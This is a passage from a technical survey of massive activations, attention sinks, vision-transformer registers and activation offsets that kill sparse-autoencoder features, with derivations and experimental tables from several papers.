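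Their intervention suggests that this coordinate is not the only part of the trigger. They overwrote it on the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 89% when the coordinate was set to zero, and fell to about 46% only at values of −7.5 or lower. Either the remaining coordinates can still produce a massive activation, or a much smaller activation attracts just as much attention. The first possibility would fit a trigger direction $s$ in which coordinate 894 has the largest entry but other entries also matter.

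The method finds the channel by picking the coordinate where the first and second tokens differ most, so it returns only one coordinate even if several matter. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that explaining some models may require several channels, and they do not explain why training selects a particular channel.

### One emergence layer or several

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one "Massive Emergence Layer" in each model, such as layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. It attributes the jump in activation size to RMSNorm and the feed-forward block together. If all its gains were one, RMSNorm would give every token's vector the same length. But at layer 7, the first token's vector leaves RMSNorm much longer than the others because its larger coordinates coincide with large gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies it much further.

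This is compatible with the quadratic account, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the RMSNorm gains into the weight matrices. Their $s$ and $\lambda$ therefore include the contribution that Shi and colleagues attribute to RMSNorm.

The claim that a single layer creates the massive activations is harder to defend. Qwen2.5 7B has two step-up blocks, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found several stages in Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M. In Gemma 7B, all tokens start with very long vectors, and the early layers produce the same imbalance by shortening every vector except the first token's.

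### Super weights

A *super weight* is a single parameter whose removal can raise a model's perplexity by several orders of magnitude. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that the super weight in LLaMA 2 7B is at row 2533, column 7890 of an early down-projection matrix. Row 2533 writes to one of the model's two massive coordinates, and column 7890 is one of the two main columns that Mao and colleagues identified. The super weight therefore appears to be the large entry $D_{ki}$ in the estimate $\lambda \approx D_{ki}\,ab$.

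The estimate also suggests why a large weight is not necessarily critical. A large $D_{ki}$ matters only if the matching rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ are long and nearly parallel, and if some token's input vector lines up with them. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that removing the largest weights did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B. Qwen's largest weights had a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, which does have critical super weights.

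The super weight alone is also not enough to produce the extreme activations. In the compression study, low-rank approximations of the LLaMA 2 matrix could recover the super weight without recovering these activations. This makes sense if the output also depends on other entries, such as those in column 10411.

### Hybrid models

Some recent models replace most attention layers with *linear attention*, which keeps a running memory of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that these hybrids write massive activations repeatedly, and that the values peak just before each remaining full-attention layer. In one case they traced in detail, layer 11 wrote a value that the full-attention layer after it largely canceled.

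The peaks merge as full attention becomes more frequent. In 1.3-billion-parameter hybrids based on Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, the layers between two peaks averaged 18% of the peak height when one layer in 12 used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. With full attention in every layer, the peaks become the long plateau of an ordinary transformer. Similar patterns appeared in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters.

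Su and colleagues tested whether the peaks depend on full attention or only on depth by training small hybrids with a single full-attention layer placed early, in the middle or late. The peak moved with that layer, which is strong evidence that these networks produce massive activations for the full-attention layer to use.

They also set the first token's four largest coordinates to zero at the input to every full-attention layer. Average accuracy over ten tasks in six models fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell most when the model had to retrieve a detail from the text. It dropped from 37% to 4% on one retrieval test, but only from 70% to 67% on a test of physical common sense. Setting four random coordinates to zero made little difference in the two models where they tried it.

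### One long vector and the compression valley

Massive activations also explain why the middle layers of many models appear to use very few directions. If the first hidden state in a 128-token text is 1,000 times longer than each of the others, that state accounts for 99.99% of the total squared length (1,000,000 out of 1,000,127), so its direction dominates.

The bound on $p_1$ that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved makes this exact, and its proof is short. Let the rows of $X$ be the hidden states $x_0, \dots, x_{127}$. The largest squared singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the maximum of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all directions $v$ of length 1, so any particular $v$ gives a lower bound. Choosing the first token's own direction, $v = x_0/\|x_0\|$, gives

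$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; \|x_0\|^2 + \sum_{i\ne 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i \;=\; M + \alpha R,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. Dividing by the total, $M+R$, gives the bound.

A dominant direction forces the entropy of the singular values to be low. With $p_j = \sigma_j^2/\sum_k\sigma_k^2$, this entropy is $H = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j$. If $r$ is the number of nonzero singular values and $p$ is the lower bound on $p_1$, then for a dominant first token

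$$H \le -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1).$$

The last term assumes the worst case, where the remaining squared length is spread evenly over all the other directions. In the example, the entropy is at most 0.003 bits, compared with 7 bits for 128 equally strong directions.

Researchers had already observed such a drop in the middle layers and called it a *compression valley*. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models on 7,500 math problems. When the length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, the entropy fell below 0.5 bits. Across layers, changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. In Pythia 410M, the bound almost equaled the measured entropy in the middle layers, so the long vector accounted for nearly all of the drop.

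They confirmed the cause by removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The length of that token's vector was then at most twice that of the other tokens, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In the models with several stages, removing one stage only partly restored the entropy, while removing all of them eliminated the valley.

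Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues go further and propose that models use massive activations to compress information. As evidence, they note that the middle layers also give the best vectors for tasks such as classification and retrieval. However, the theorem concerns a matrix that includes the spike token, and the other 127 tokens can be as varied as before. PC1's share in Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Delisle and Tan left out the first token, which suggests that the other tokens often do remain as varied. Classification also depends on whether the vectors of different texts lie in a small space, and low entropy within one text does not show that they do.

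Averaging over tokens can turn a massive activation into a common offset. In the 128-token example, the first token alone adds a vector about 7.8 times as long as an ordinary hidden state to the text's average. Since that vector is nearly the same in every text, the averages of any two texts would have a cosine close to 1 even if the texts had nothing else in common.

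## Attention sinks and the purpose of massive activations

Setting massive activations to zero breaks a language model, even though their values hardly depend on the text. The best-supported explanation of their purpose involves *attention sinks*, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found the sinks while trying to run models on endless text. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and keeping only the most recent ones saves memory. With a window of 1,024 tokens, however, this raised Llama-2-13B's perplexity on a book to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well, at 5.60, so the model needed some tokens from the start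 of the text, but it hardly mattered what they were.

The heads in Llama-2-7B attended heavily to the first token from the third layer onward. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which forces each head to attend to something, and to the fact that every later position can attend to the first token.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common attention sinks are. They averaged the attention that the first token receives from all positions in a 64-token text, and counted a head as having a sink if the average exceeded 0.3. In LLaMA2-7B, 92% of heads had sinks, and in LLaMA3-8B, 99% did. The figures stayed above 90% for random tokens but fell to zero when the text was a single token repeated 64 times. In these models, identical tokens have identical hidden states, so every token in such a text has massive activations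 and the attention spreads over all of them.

### From an extreme value to a fixed key

Normalization connects the massive activation to the sink. In the earlier Llama 2 7B example, RMSNorm left a spike token with values of 55 and −32 in two coordinates and almost zero elsewhere. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the columns of a head's key matrix that read those two coordinates, the token's key is

$$k_s \approx 55\,c_1 - 32\,c_2 .$$

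This vector is nearly the same for every spike token in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens typically occupied only one or two of a head's 128 dimensions.

Whether a head develops a sink then depends on its queries. In the sink head that they plotted, the queries of ordinary tokens lay closer to the fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In a head without a sink, the queries were about equally far from both. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B is shorter than the average key, so its high scores come from its small angle to the queries. The queries of a sink head must therefore share a component along $k_s$, which is the kind of drift in the mean query that can sharpen attention. Consistent with this account, Shi and colleagues found that sinks appear in the layer right after the one that creates the massive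 activations.

### How a head does nothing

A sink lets a head switch itself off if the sink's value vector is small. Suppose that a token can see a sink, whose value vector has length 0.05, and three ordinary tokens, whose value vectors have length 1. The head's score is 5 for the sink and 0 for each of the others. The softmax gives

$$a_{\text{sink}} = \frac{e^5}{e^5+3} = 0.980, \qquad a_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{e^5+3} = 0.007 .$$

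The output's length is at most 0.980 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.0066 ≈ 0.07, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Without the sink, the head would add the average of the three values, even if none were relevant.

If an ordinary token is a good match and scores 9, it receives a weight of 0.98 and the head passes on its value almost unchanged. The sink's score acts as a threshold that a real match has to exceed.

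*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. In the paper's example, the beginning-of-sequence token had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest. The head is in the first layer, before any feed-forward block has run, so its sink cannot depend on a massive activation that such a block writes.

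Idle heads seem to be very common. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added gates that can cut the connection between any two tokens, then fine-tuned models to use as few connections as possible. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its connections, far fewer than one per token in each head, while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with loss rising from 2.25 to about 2.29. Fine-tuning may have made some active heads idle, but evidently most attention connections can be removed with little harm.

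### A missing bias in the softmax

If heads only need somewhere to put unused attention, giving them a dedicated place should remove the sink from the first token. Gu and colleagues tested this by training language models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters. In some, every head had an extra learned key with a fixed value vector. Others used a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to one.

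| Attention | Heads with a sink on the first token | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Extra key, value of zero | 0.0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Extra key, value of length 20 | 25.9% | 1.5% | 3.71 |
| Extra value added to the output, no key | 17.5% | – | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4% | – | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to sum to one | 30.2% | – | 3.74 |

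The extra key became the sink when its value was zero, and the model no longer developed massive activations. When its value was large, attending to it was no longer harmless, and the sink moved back to the first token. The last two rows show that the sum-to-one constraint matters more than the softmax's exponential. At one billion parameters, the sigmoid cut the share of heads with sinks from 45% to 2%, and the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

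A model also seems to need control over the threshold. Xiao and colleagues tried adding 1 to the softmax's denominator, which is equivalent to adding a sink whose key and value are both zero, so that its score is 0 for every query. In a 160-million-parameter model, this did not fully replace the opening tokens. Perplexity was 19.90 with one opening token in memory and 18.01 with four. A model trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text reached 18.01 with that token alone.

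These results support Sun, Chen and colleagues' description of massive activations as fixed biases. They also make it more specific, because the bias that the attention heads lack is in the keys.

### Training without spikes or without sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues separated attention sinks from massive activations by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models and changing one part of the design at a time. Their *sink ratio* is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives an average attention weight above 0.3.

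| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm, 32 heads of dimension 128 | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich normalization | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Sandwich normalization, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| 32 heads of dimension 8 | 291 | 4.1% | 11.3 |
| 512 heads of dimension 8 | 1,205 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
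| Gate for each channel, computed from the hidden state | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Gate for each head, computed from the hidden state | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One gate for all heads, computed from the hidden state | 316 | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| Fixed gate for each channel | 1,922 | 42.2% | 10.1 |

*Sandwich normalization* normalizes each block's output as well as its input, so no single block can add an enormous value. *DynamicTanh* replaces RMSNorm with a bounded function applied to each coordinate separately, so one large coordinate no longer shrinks the others. Both designs greatly reduced massive activations without raising perplexity, but the attention sinks remained. With DynamicTanh, the first token was still a sink, but the model had to distinguish it by something other than a massive activation.

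*Gated attention* removes the sinks instead. It multiplies a head's output by learned factors that depend on the current hidden state, so factors near zero can switch the head off directly. Fixed gates barely affected the sinks because their values do not change with the text. A single gate shared by all heads was only partly effective, probably because it cannot switch off one head while leaving another on.

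Heads with only eight dimensions also had few sinks, which fits the geometric account, since so few dimensions leave little room to separate the sink's key from the others. This change raised perplexity more, to 11.3, or to 10.7 when Sun, Canziani and colleagues added enough heads to keep the total size of the attention layer the same.

Other runs show that the size of massive activations is only loosely related to the sink ratio. Turning off weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275 but lowered the sink ratio to 34%, while doubling the training data lowered the largest activation to 1,848 and raised the sink ratio to 63%. Massive activations also appeared when single linear layers replaced the feed-forward blocks, although they reached only 688. The quadratic amplifier therefore produces massive activations efficiently, but other designs can build them up gradually.

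Perplexity is a limited measure of the cost of these changes. It could miss a weakness in retrieving details from the text, the ability that suffered most when Su and colleagues zeroed massive activations in hybrid models. (The size of the training runs is also unclear. The stated budget is 100 billion tokens, but the listed 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens come to 10 billion.)

### Limiting how much tokens mix

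Barbero and colleagues argue more broadly that deep models need sinks to limit how quickly attention makes hidden states alike.

Their argument starts from how strongly a change in token $i$'s input can affect token $j$'s hidden state $L$ layers later:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(\ell)} .$$

Each path visits one token per layer. $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ combines the attention weights for one step with a term for staying at the same token, and $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. If every ordinary token gives 90% of its attention to the sink, at most 10% remains for each step between ordinary tokens. With one head, two such steps contribute a factor of at most 0.01. A change to an ordinary token cannot spread through the sink, because the sink is the first token and cannot attend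 to later ones. The bound treats the attention weights as constant, so it leaves out the effect of a change on those weights.

To test this in Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. But this could be because a model that has always seen this token malfunctions without it. In their own 120-million-parameter models, removing a token that had always come first in training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

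The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. However, the largest model has 16,128 heads and the smallest has 1,024, so a larger share of its heads may be idle at any moment because they are more specialized. Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia.

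*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and other tokens. Removing the sink token's value vector restored the sinks even after the researchers had fully suppressed the massive activations. This agrees with the experiments on extra keys, where a sink formed only if attending to it was harmless.

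### Short-range attention

The mixing theory predicts more sinks in models that train on longer texts, but the experiments conflict. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on 5 billion tokens each and found almost no sinks when the training texts were 128 tokens long, but many when they were longer. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the sink ratio hardly changed with maximum length, from 42% for texts of up to 256 tokens to 46% for texts of up to 4,096. The larger models may have had enough training to develop sinks at any length.

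In the larger models, the sink ratio depended on whether training included predictions from short contexts. It fell to 13% when only positions 1,024 to 4,096 counted toward the loss, and to 1.2% when only positions 2,048 to 4,096 did. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly support short-range attention. A head that attends to nearby words can put its unused attention on the first token instead of on distant text.

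The measurement weakens this conclusion. If they computed the sink ratio on 64-token texts throughout, as they state, they tested these models at positions where the models had never been trained to make predictions. The models could still have had sinks in longer texts.

### Keeping gradients under control

Pre-norm blocks rescale their input, so making an already extreme value ten times larger hardly changes what the next block computes. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, therefore looked for a reason in the backward pass, which computes the gradients for training. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $t$, the gradient on the sink's value vector is

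$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_t a_{ts}\,g_t .$$

When 1,000 later tokens each give the sink a weight of 0.5, the component their gradients share is multiplied by 500 when they sum at the sink. RMSNorm can counteract this because it divides the backward gradient by roughly the size of its input, so a hidden state 1,000 times larger than usual shrinks the gradient 1,000-fold.

In models with 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, the gradients on values and keys did peak sharply at the first token. RMSNorm also shrank these gradients in inverse proportion to the norm of the hidden state, but this follows from its formula, so it is not separate evidence that massive activations exist to shrink gradients.

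Chen and Yao's intervention is more informative. *V-scale* multiplies each value vector $v$ by $\|v\|^2/(\|v\|^2+C)$, where $C$ is now a learned constant for each head. This leaves long value vectors almost unchanged but shrinks short ones, such as the sink's, and the gradients that pass through them. Models trained with V-scale kept their sinks and had smaller massive activations, as the theory predicts.

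However, V-scale also makes the sink's value smaller in the forward pass. If massive activations serve to make attending to the sink harmless, this smaller value also reduces the need for them. The gradient account is also hard to reconcile with the model trained only on positions 1,024 to 4,096. Its largest activation was 38,470, ten times the usual size, although it appeared to have few sinks.

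### What softmax attention provably needs

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. The task it studies resembles the apostrophe head's job. Each sequence starts with a fixed token and contains one trigger at a random later position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the first. At every other position, it must output zero.

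For a single softmax attention layer, the first theorem states that if the worst-case error is small enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every non-trigger position after the first gives the first token a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some non-trigger position gives substantial weight to an ordinary token.
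2. The output there must be close to zero, so the layer's value map must send that token to nearly zero.
3. This has to happen for a whole range of tokens, including pairs that differ clearly in some coordinate.
4. At the trigger, the layer must report an average that depends on that coordinate, but the value map has erased it.

With several layers, the guarantee is weaker because only one layer has to show a sink, at one or more positions. Ran-Milo also constructs a ReLU attention layer that solves the task exactly without a sink. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights sum to one. Consistent with these results, trained models showed strong sinks with softmax and none with ReLU.

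The theorems concern networks made only of attention layers, and Ran-Milo notes that sinks do not appear in gated attention. The theorems also do not imply that massive activations are necessary, because the proof marks the first token with an ordinary coordinate equal to 1, and that is enough for a sink.

Claims of necessity therefore need to specify what is necessary and for which network. Zeroing massive activations shows that a trained model can depend on them completely, but another model trained with different normalization can do just as well without them. The case that sinks are necessary is stronger, because a softmax head with no gate needs some way to add almost nothing to the output, though the sink doesn't have to be a word in the text.

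### Registers in vision transformers

In vision transformers, extreme values occur at certain image patches, since images have no opening word. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied the largest DINOv2 model, which learns from images without labels. At its output, most patches had vectors shorter than 100, but 2.4% had vectors longer than 150. These *high-norm patches* tended to lie in uniform areas such as backgrounds, where a patch adds little to what its neighbors already show.

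Darcet and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on single patch vectors to find out what information the vectors contained. The last column gives the results for the class token, which represents the whole image.

| Task (accuracy, %) | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| ImageNet classes | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Types of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
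| Types of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

High-norm patches had lost much of the information about their location but held a lot about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses redundant patches as working memory. In language models, by contrast, spike tokens are almost constant. The two findings are compatible if the extreme coordinates stay constant while the others carry the information about the image, since a linear classifier can use small coordinates as well as large ones.

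To give the model a better place for this work, they added *registers*, extra learned tokens that enter with the image patches and that the model discards at the end. This eliminated the high-norm patches. A smaller DINOv2 model's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score on a benchmark for finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4. OpenCLIP's score on the same benchmark fell from 38.8 to 37.1, so removing high-norm patches does not always help. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create these patches.

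Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this work on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*. Darcet and colleagues had found high-norm patches only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small DeiT3 and OpenCLIP models. In DINOv2-L, some patches drew a lot of attention without having high norms, which suggests that sinks can occur without extreme values in vision models too. However, they measured the norms only near the output, so they would have missed extreme values that an earlier block had already canceled.

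### Nearly constant, but in use

The spike token's whole hidden state, like its massive activations, is nearly constant across inputs. When Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B inputs from different tasks, the first token's hidden state had nearly the same length and direction for all of them once the massive activation had appeared.

They suspected that such a rigid vector makes attention less responsive to context, so they set some coordinates of its normalized version to zero before attention. This weakened the sinks without removing them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The gains are small, but they suggest that the sinks in a trained model can be stronger than necessary.

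The amount of attention each head gives to the sink does vary with the text. The apostrophe head uses the same key and value every time it is idle, but whether it is idle depends on the previous token. The attention weights and the head's output are therefore better places to look for information about the text than the massive activation, which is almost the same whether or not the head is idle.

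## Activation offsets and dead features in sparse autoencoders

Coordinates that are large and nearly constant carry little information about an input, but they can disable most features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for finding concepts in hidden states. Much of this damage is present before SAE training begins, and the offset ratio $\gamma$ predicts its extent.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

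Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to unrelated inputs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and gives each concept its own direction. An SAE tries to recover those directions in a large dictionary, ideally with one concept for each dictionary member, or *feature*. It computes

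$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = b+\sum_i z_i d_i .$$

The encoder matrix $W$ has one row $w_i$ for each feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the result $z_i$ is the feature's activation. The decoder multiplies each activation by the feature's direction $d_i$ and adds back the bias $b$.

Training minimizes the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$. A large dictionary can rebuild the same vector in many ways, so training must also keep most features inactive. Bricken and colleagues added an L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_i z_i$, which pushes most activations to zero but also shrinks the rest. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead used *TopK* SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest activations for each input and set the others to zero, without an L1 penalty.

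A dead feature is one that never activates. Its encoder weights receive no gradient from the reconstruction error, so they cannot improve. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures.

### A constant part and a varying part

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on many models. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3. In ESM3, a protein language model, the rate ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer. These differences therefore had to come from the activations.

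If the biases start at zero, the number that a feature passes to ReLU has two parts:

$$w_i\cdot x = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{varies with the input}} .$$

Cloud A, the cube moved to (10±1, ±1, ±1), shows what happens when the constant part dominates:

| Encoder row $w$ | Constant part | Varying part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 10 | −1 to 1 | Fires on every point |
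| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 6 | −1.4 to 1.4 | Always positive, but always below the first feature |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −1 to 1 | Positive on half of the points |
| (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −6 | −1.4 to 1.4 | Never positive |

With ReLU alone, only the last feature is dead. In a TopK SAE with $k=1$, the first feature is always selected, so the other three are dead. The direction of a feature's random starting weights relative to the mean can therefore determine whether the feature ever fires.

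### Deriving the death rate

Simon and colleagues turn this into a formula for the share of features that are dead at the start:

1. Treat $w$ as a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. Its dot product with a fixed vector $v$ is approximately Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation $\|v\|/\sqrt d$.
2. Across features, the constant part therefore has a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt d$. For a typical feature, the varying part has a standard deviation of $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt d$ across inputs.
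3. Among $N$ inputs, the largest varying part is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. For $N = 100{,}000$, $C\approx4.26$.
4. A feature is dead if even this largest value cannot lift it above zero, which means that $w\cdot\mu < -C\,\|\sigma\|/\sqrt d$.

Dividing both sides by the standard deviation of the constant part gives

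$$P(\text{dead under ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The number of dimensions cancels out, and the number of inputs has little effect, since $C$ rises only from 3.72 to 4.75 as $N$ goes from ten thousand to a million.

Under TopK, a feature has to rank among the top $k$ of $n$ features at least once. When $\gamma$ is large, the constant parts settle the ranking, so almost the same $k$ features win on every input. The bar is then the constant part that only a fraction $k/n$ of features exceed, or $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations. Replacing zero with this bar gives

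$$P(\text{dead under TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

For $k=64$ and $n=8192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. The TopK column below also counts features that ReLU has already silenced.

| $\gamma$ | Dead under ReLU | Dead under TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Limit for very large $\gamma$ | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK formula is accurate only for $\gamma$ above about 3, so the 3% in the first row is unreliable. The formula ignores the varying parts of the competing features, which raise the reading a feature needs to enter the top $k$. Across all features, the readings on an input $x$ have a standard deviation of $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, whereas the formula uses $\|\mu\|/\sqrt d$. Correcting this multiplies $t_k$ by $\sqrt{1+1/\gamma^2}$, which raises the estimate at $\gamma=1$ to 20% but hardly changes the others.

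Both formulas also assume that the varying part is Gaussian. If its tails are heavier, an occasional extreme input can activate a feature that was predicted to be dead. In one layer of ESM3, the largest varying part was typically 8 standard deviations, instead of the 4.3 expected for a Gaussian. In some layers of the protein models with $\gamma$ between 5 and 15, 5–15% fewer features were dead under ReLU than predicted.

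### Evidence from 454 layers

In synthetic data, Simon and colleagues changed the offset while holding everything else fixed. Feature deaths rose steadily with $\gamma$ and closely followed the ReLU curve. Changing the spread instead of the mean gave the same curves, so feature deaths depend on the ratio of the mean to the spread.

They then measured SAEs at initialization on 454 layers from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the death rate was 0.82 under ReLU and 0.89 under TopK. Layers of the same model resemble one another, so the 454 layers amount to far fewer independent tests, but the relationship also held within model families. The predicted death rate was also accurate for AlphaFold3, where a $\gamma$ of about 15 predicts 98% dead features under TopK and the measured rate was about 98%.

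To measure $\gamma$ on real activations, they first normalized each token's vector separately, because a few very long vectors inflate $\|\sigma\|$ and make $\gamma$ look too small. Rescaling a vector doesn't change which features rank highest on it. Without this step, the correlation between $\gamma$ and feature death across layers of the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, so a low raw $\gamma$ doesn't guarantee that an SAE will start with live features.

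### Why training repairs the offset slowly

An SAE could remove the offset by learning a bias $b$ equal to $\mu$. In the synthetic experiments, the bias covered 99% of the distance to $\mu$ within about 200,000 steps when $\gamma$ was 5 or less. With $\gamma$ around 20, it had covered only 90% after 2 million steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or above, it had covered 50–70%, and 75–90% of features were still dead.

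The bias approaches $\mu$ slowly because the live features learn to reconstruct the mean first, which leaves less error to drive the bias's learning. The features learn faster because a small change to an encoder weight is multiplied by a large input, while the effect of a change to the bias doesn't depend on the input's size. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights at a $\gamma$ of 20, the bias reached 99% of $\mu$ in 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps of normal training.

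The length of the mean also matters, not just its ratio to the spread. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both had a $\gamma$ of about 15, and the autoencoders trained on them started with about 98% of features dead. But AlphaFold3's mean was about 80,000 units long and ESM3's about 500. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3.

At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried, 100,000 full-sized Adam steps can move each coordinate of the bias by about 100. Even if AlphaFold3's offset were spread evenly over its 384 coordinates, each would have to move by about 4,100. Simon and colleagues found that the bias had learned less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps.

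### Why auxiliary losses help only in part

Gao and colleagues revive dead features with an auxiliary loss called *AuxK*, which trains the dead features with the largest activations, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the live features. They also initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. With both methods, only 7% of features were dead in an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4.

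AuxK cannot directly revive a feature whose pre-activation is always negative. Simon and colleagues point out that the loss applies ReLU first, so the feature's activation is still zero and it receives no gradient. Only a change in the bias can make it active.

Features that are positive but never rank in the top K usually recover without help. In the synthetic runs, this took about 200,000 steps. The selected features first grow to reconstruct the mean and then shrink, which lowers the activation other features need to be selected. But the same decline pushes some features below zero, where they die under ReLU. At a $\gamma$ of 20, these new deaths canceled half of the recoveries, and at 30 they canceled nearly all of them.

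AuxK helps mainly by preventing these new deaths, which it did up to a $\gamma$ of about 20. It did not make the bias learn faster. At higher $\gamma$, most features that stay dead were already negative at the start, so preventing new deaths makes little difference. On a middle layer of ESM3 with a $\gamma$ of about 8, AuxK cut the final death rate from about 75% to 25%.

### What centering achieves

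Initializing the bias to $\mu$ removes the constant part of the activations from the start of training. This change alone reduced the share of features dead at initialization from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On the ESM3 layer where AuxK left 25% of features dead, the share stayed near zero throughout training. It hardly changed on GPT-2 and Pythia, which have low offset ratios.

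The features also improved. In synthetic data with known feature directions, the average cosine between each true direction and its closest learned one rose from 0.38 to 0.97. For ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 biological concepts had at least one feature that detected them well ($F_1$ above 0.7):

| Features in dictionary | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
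| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

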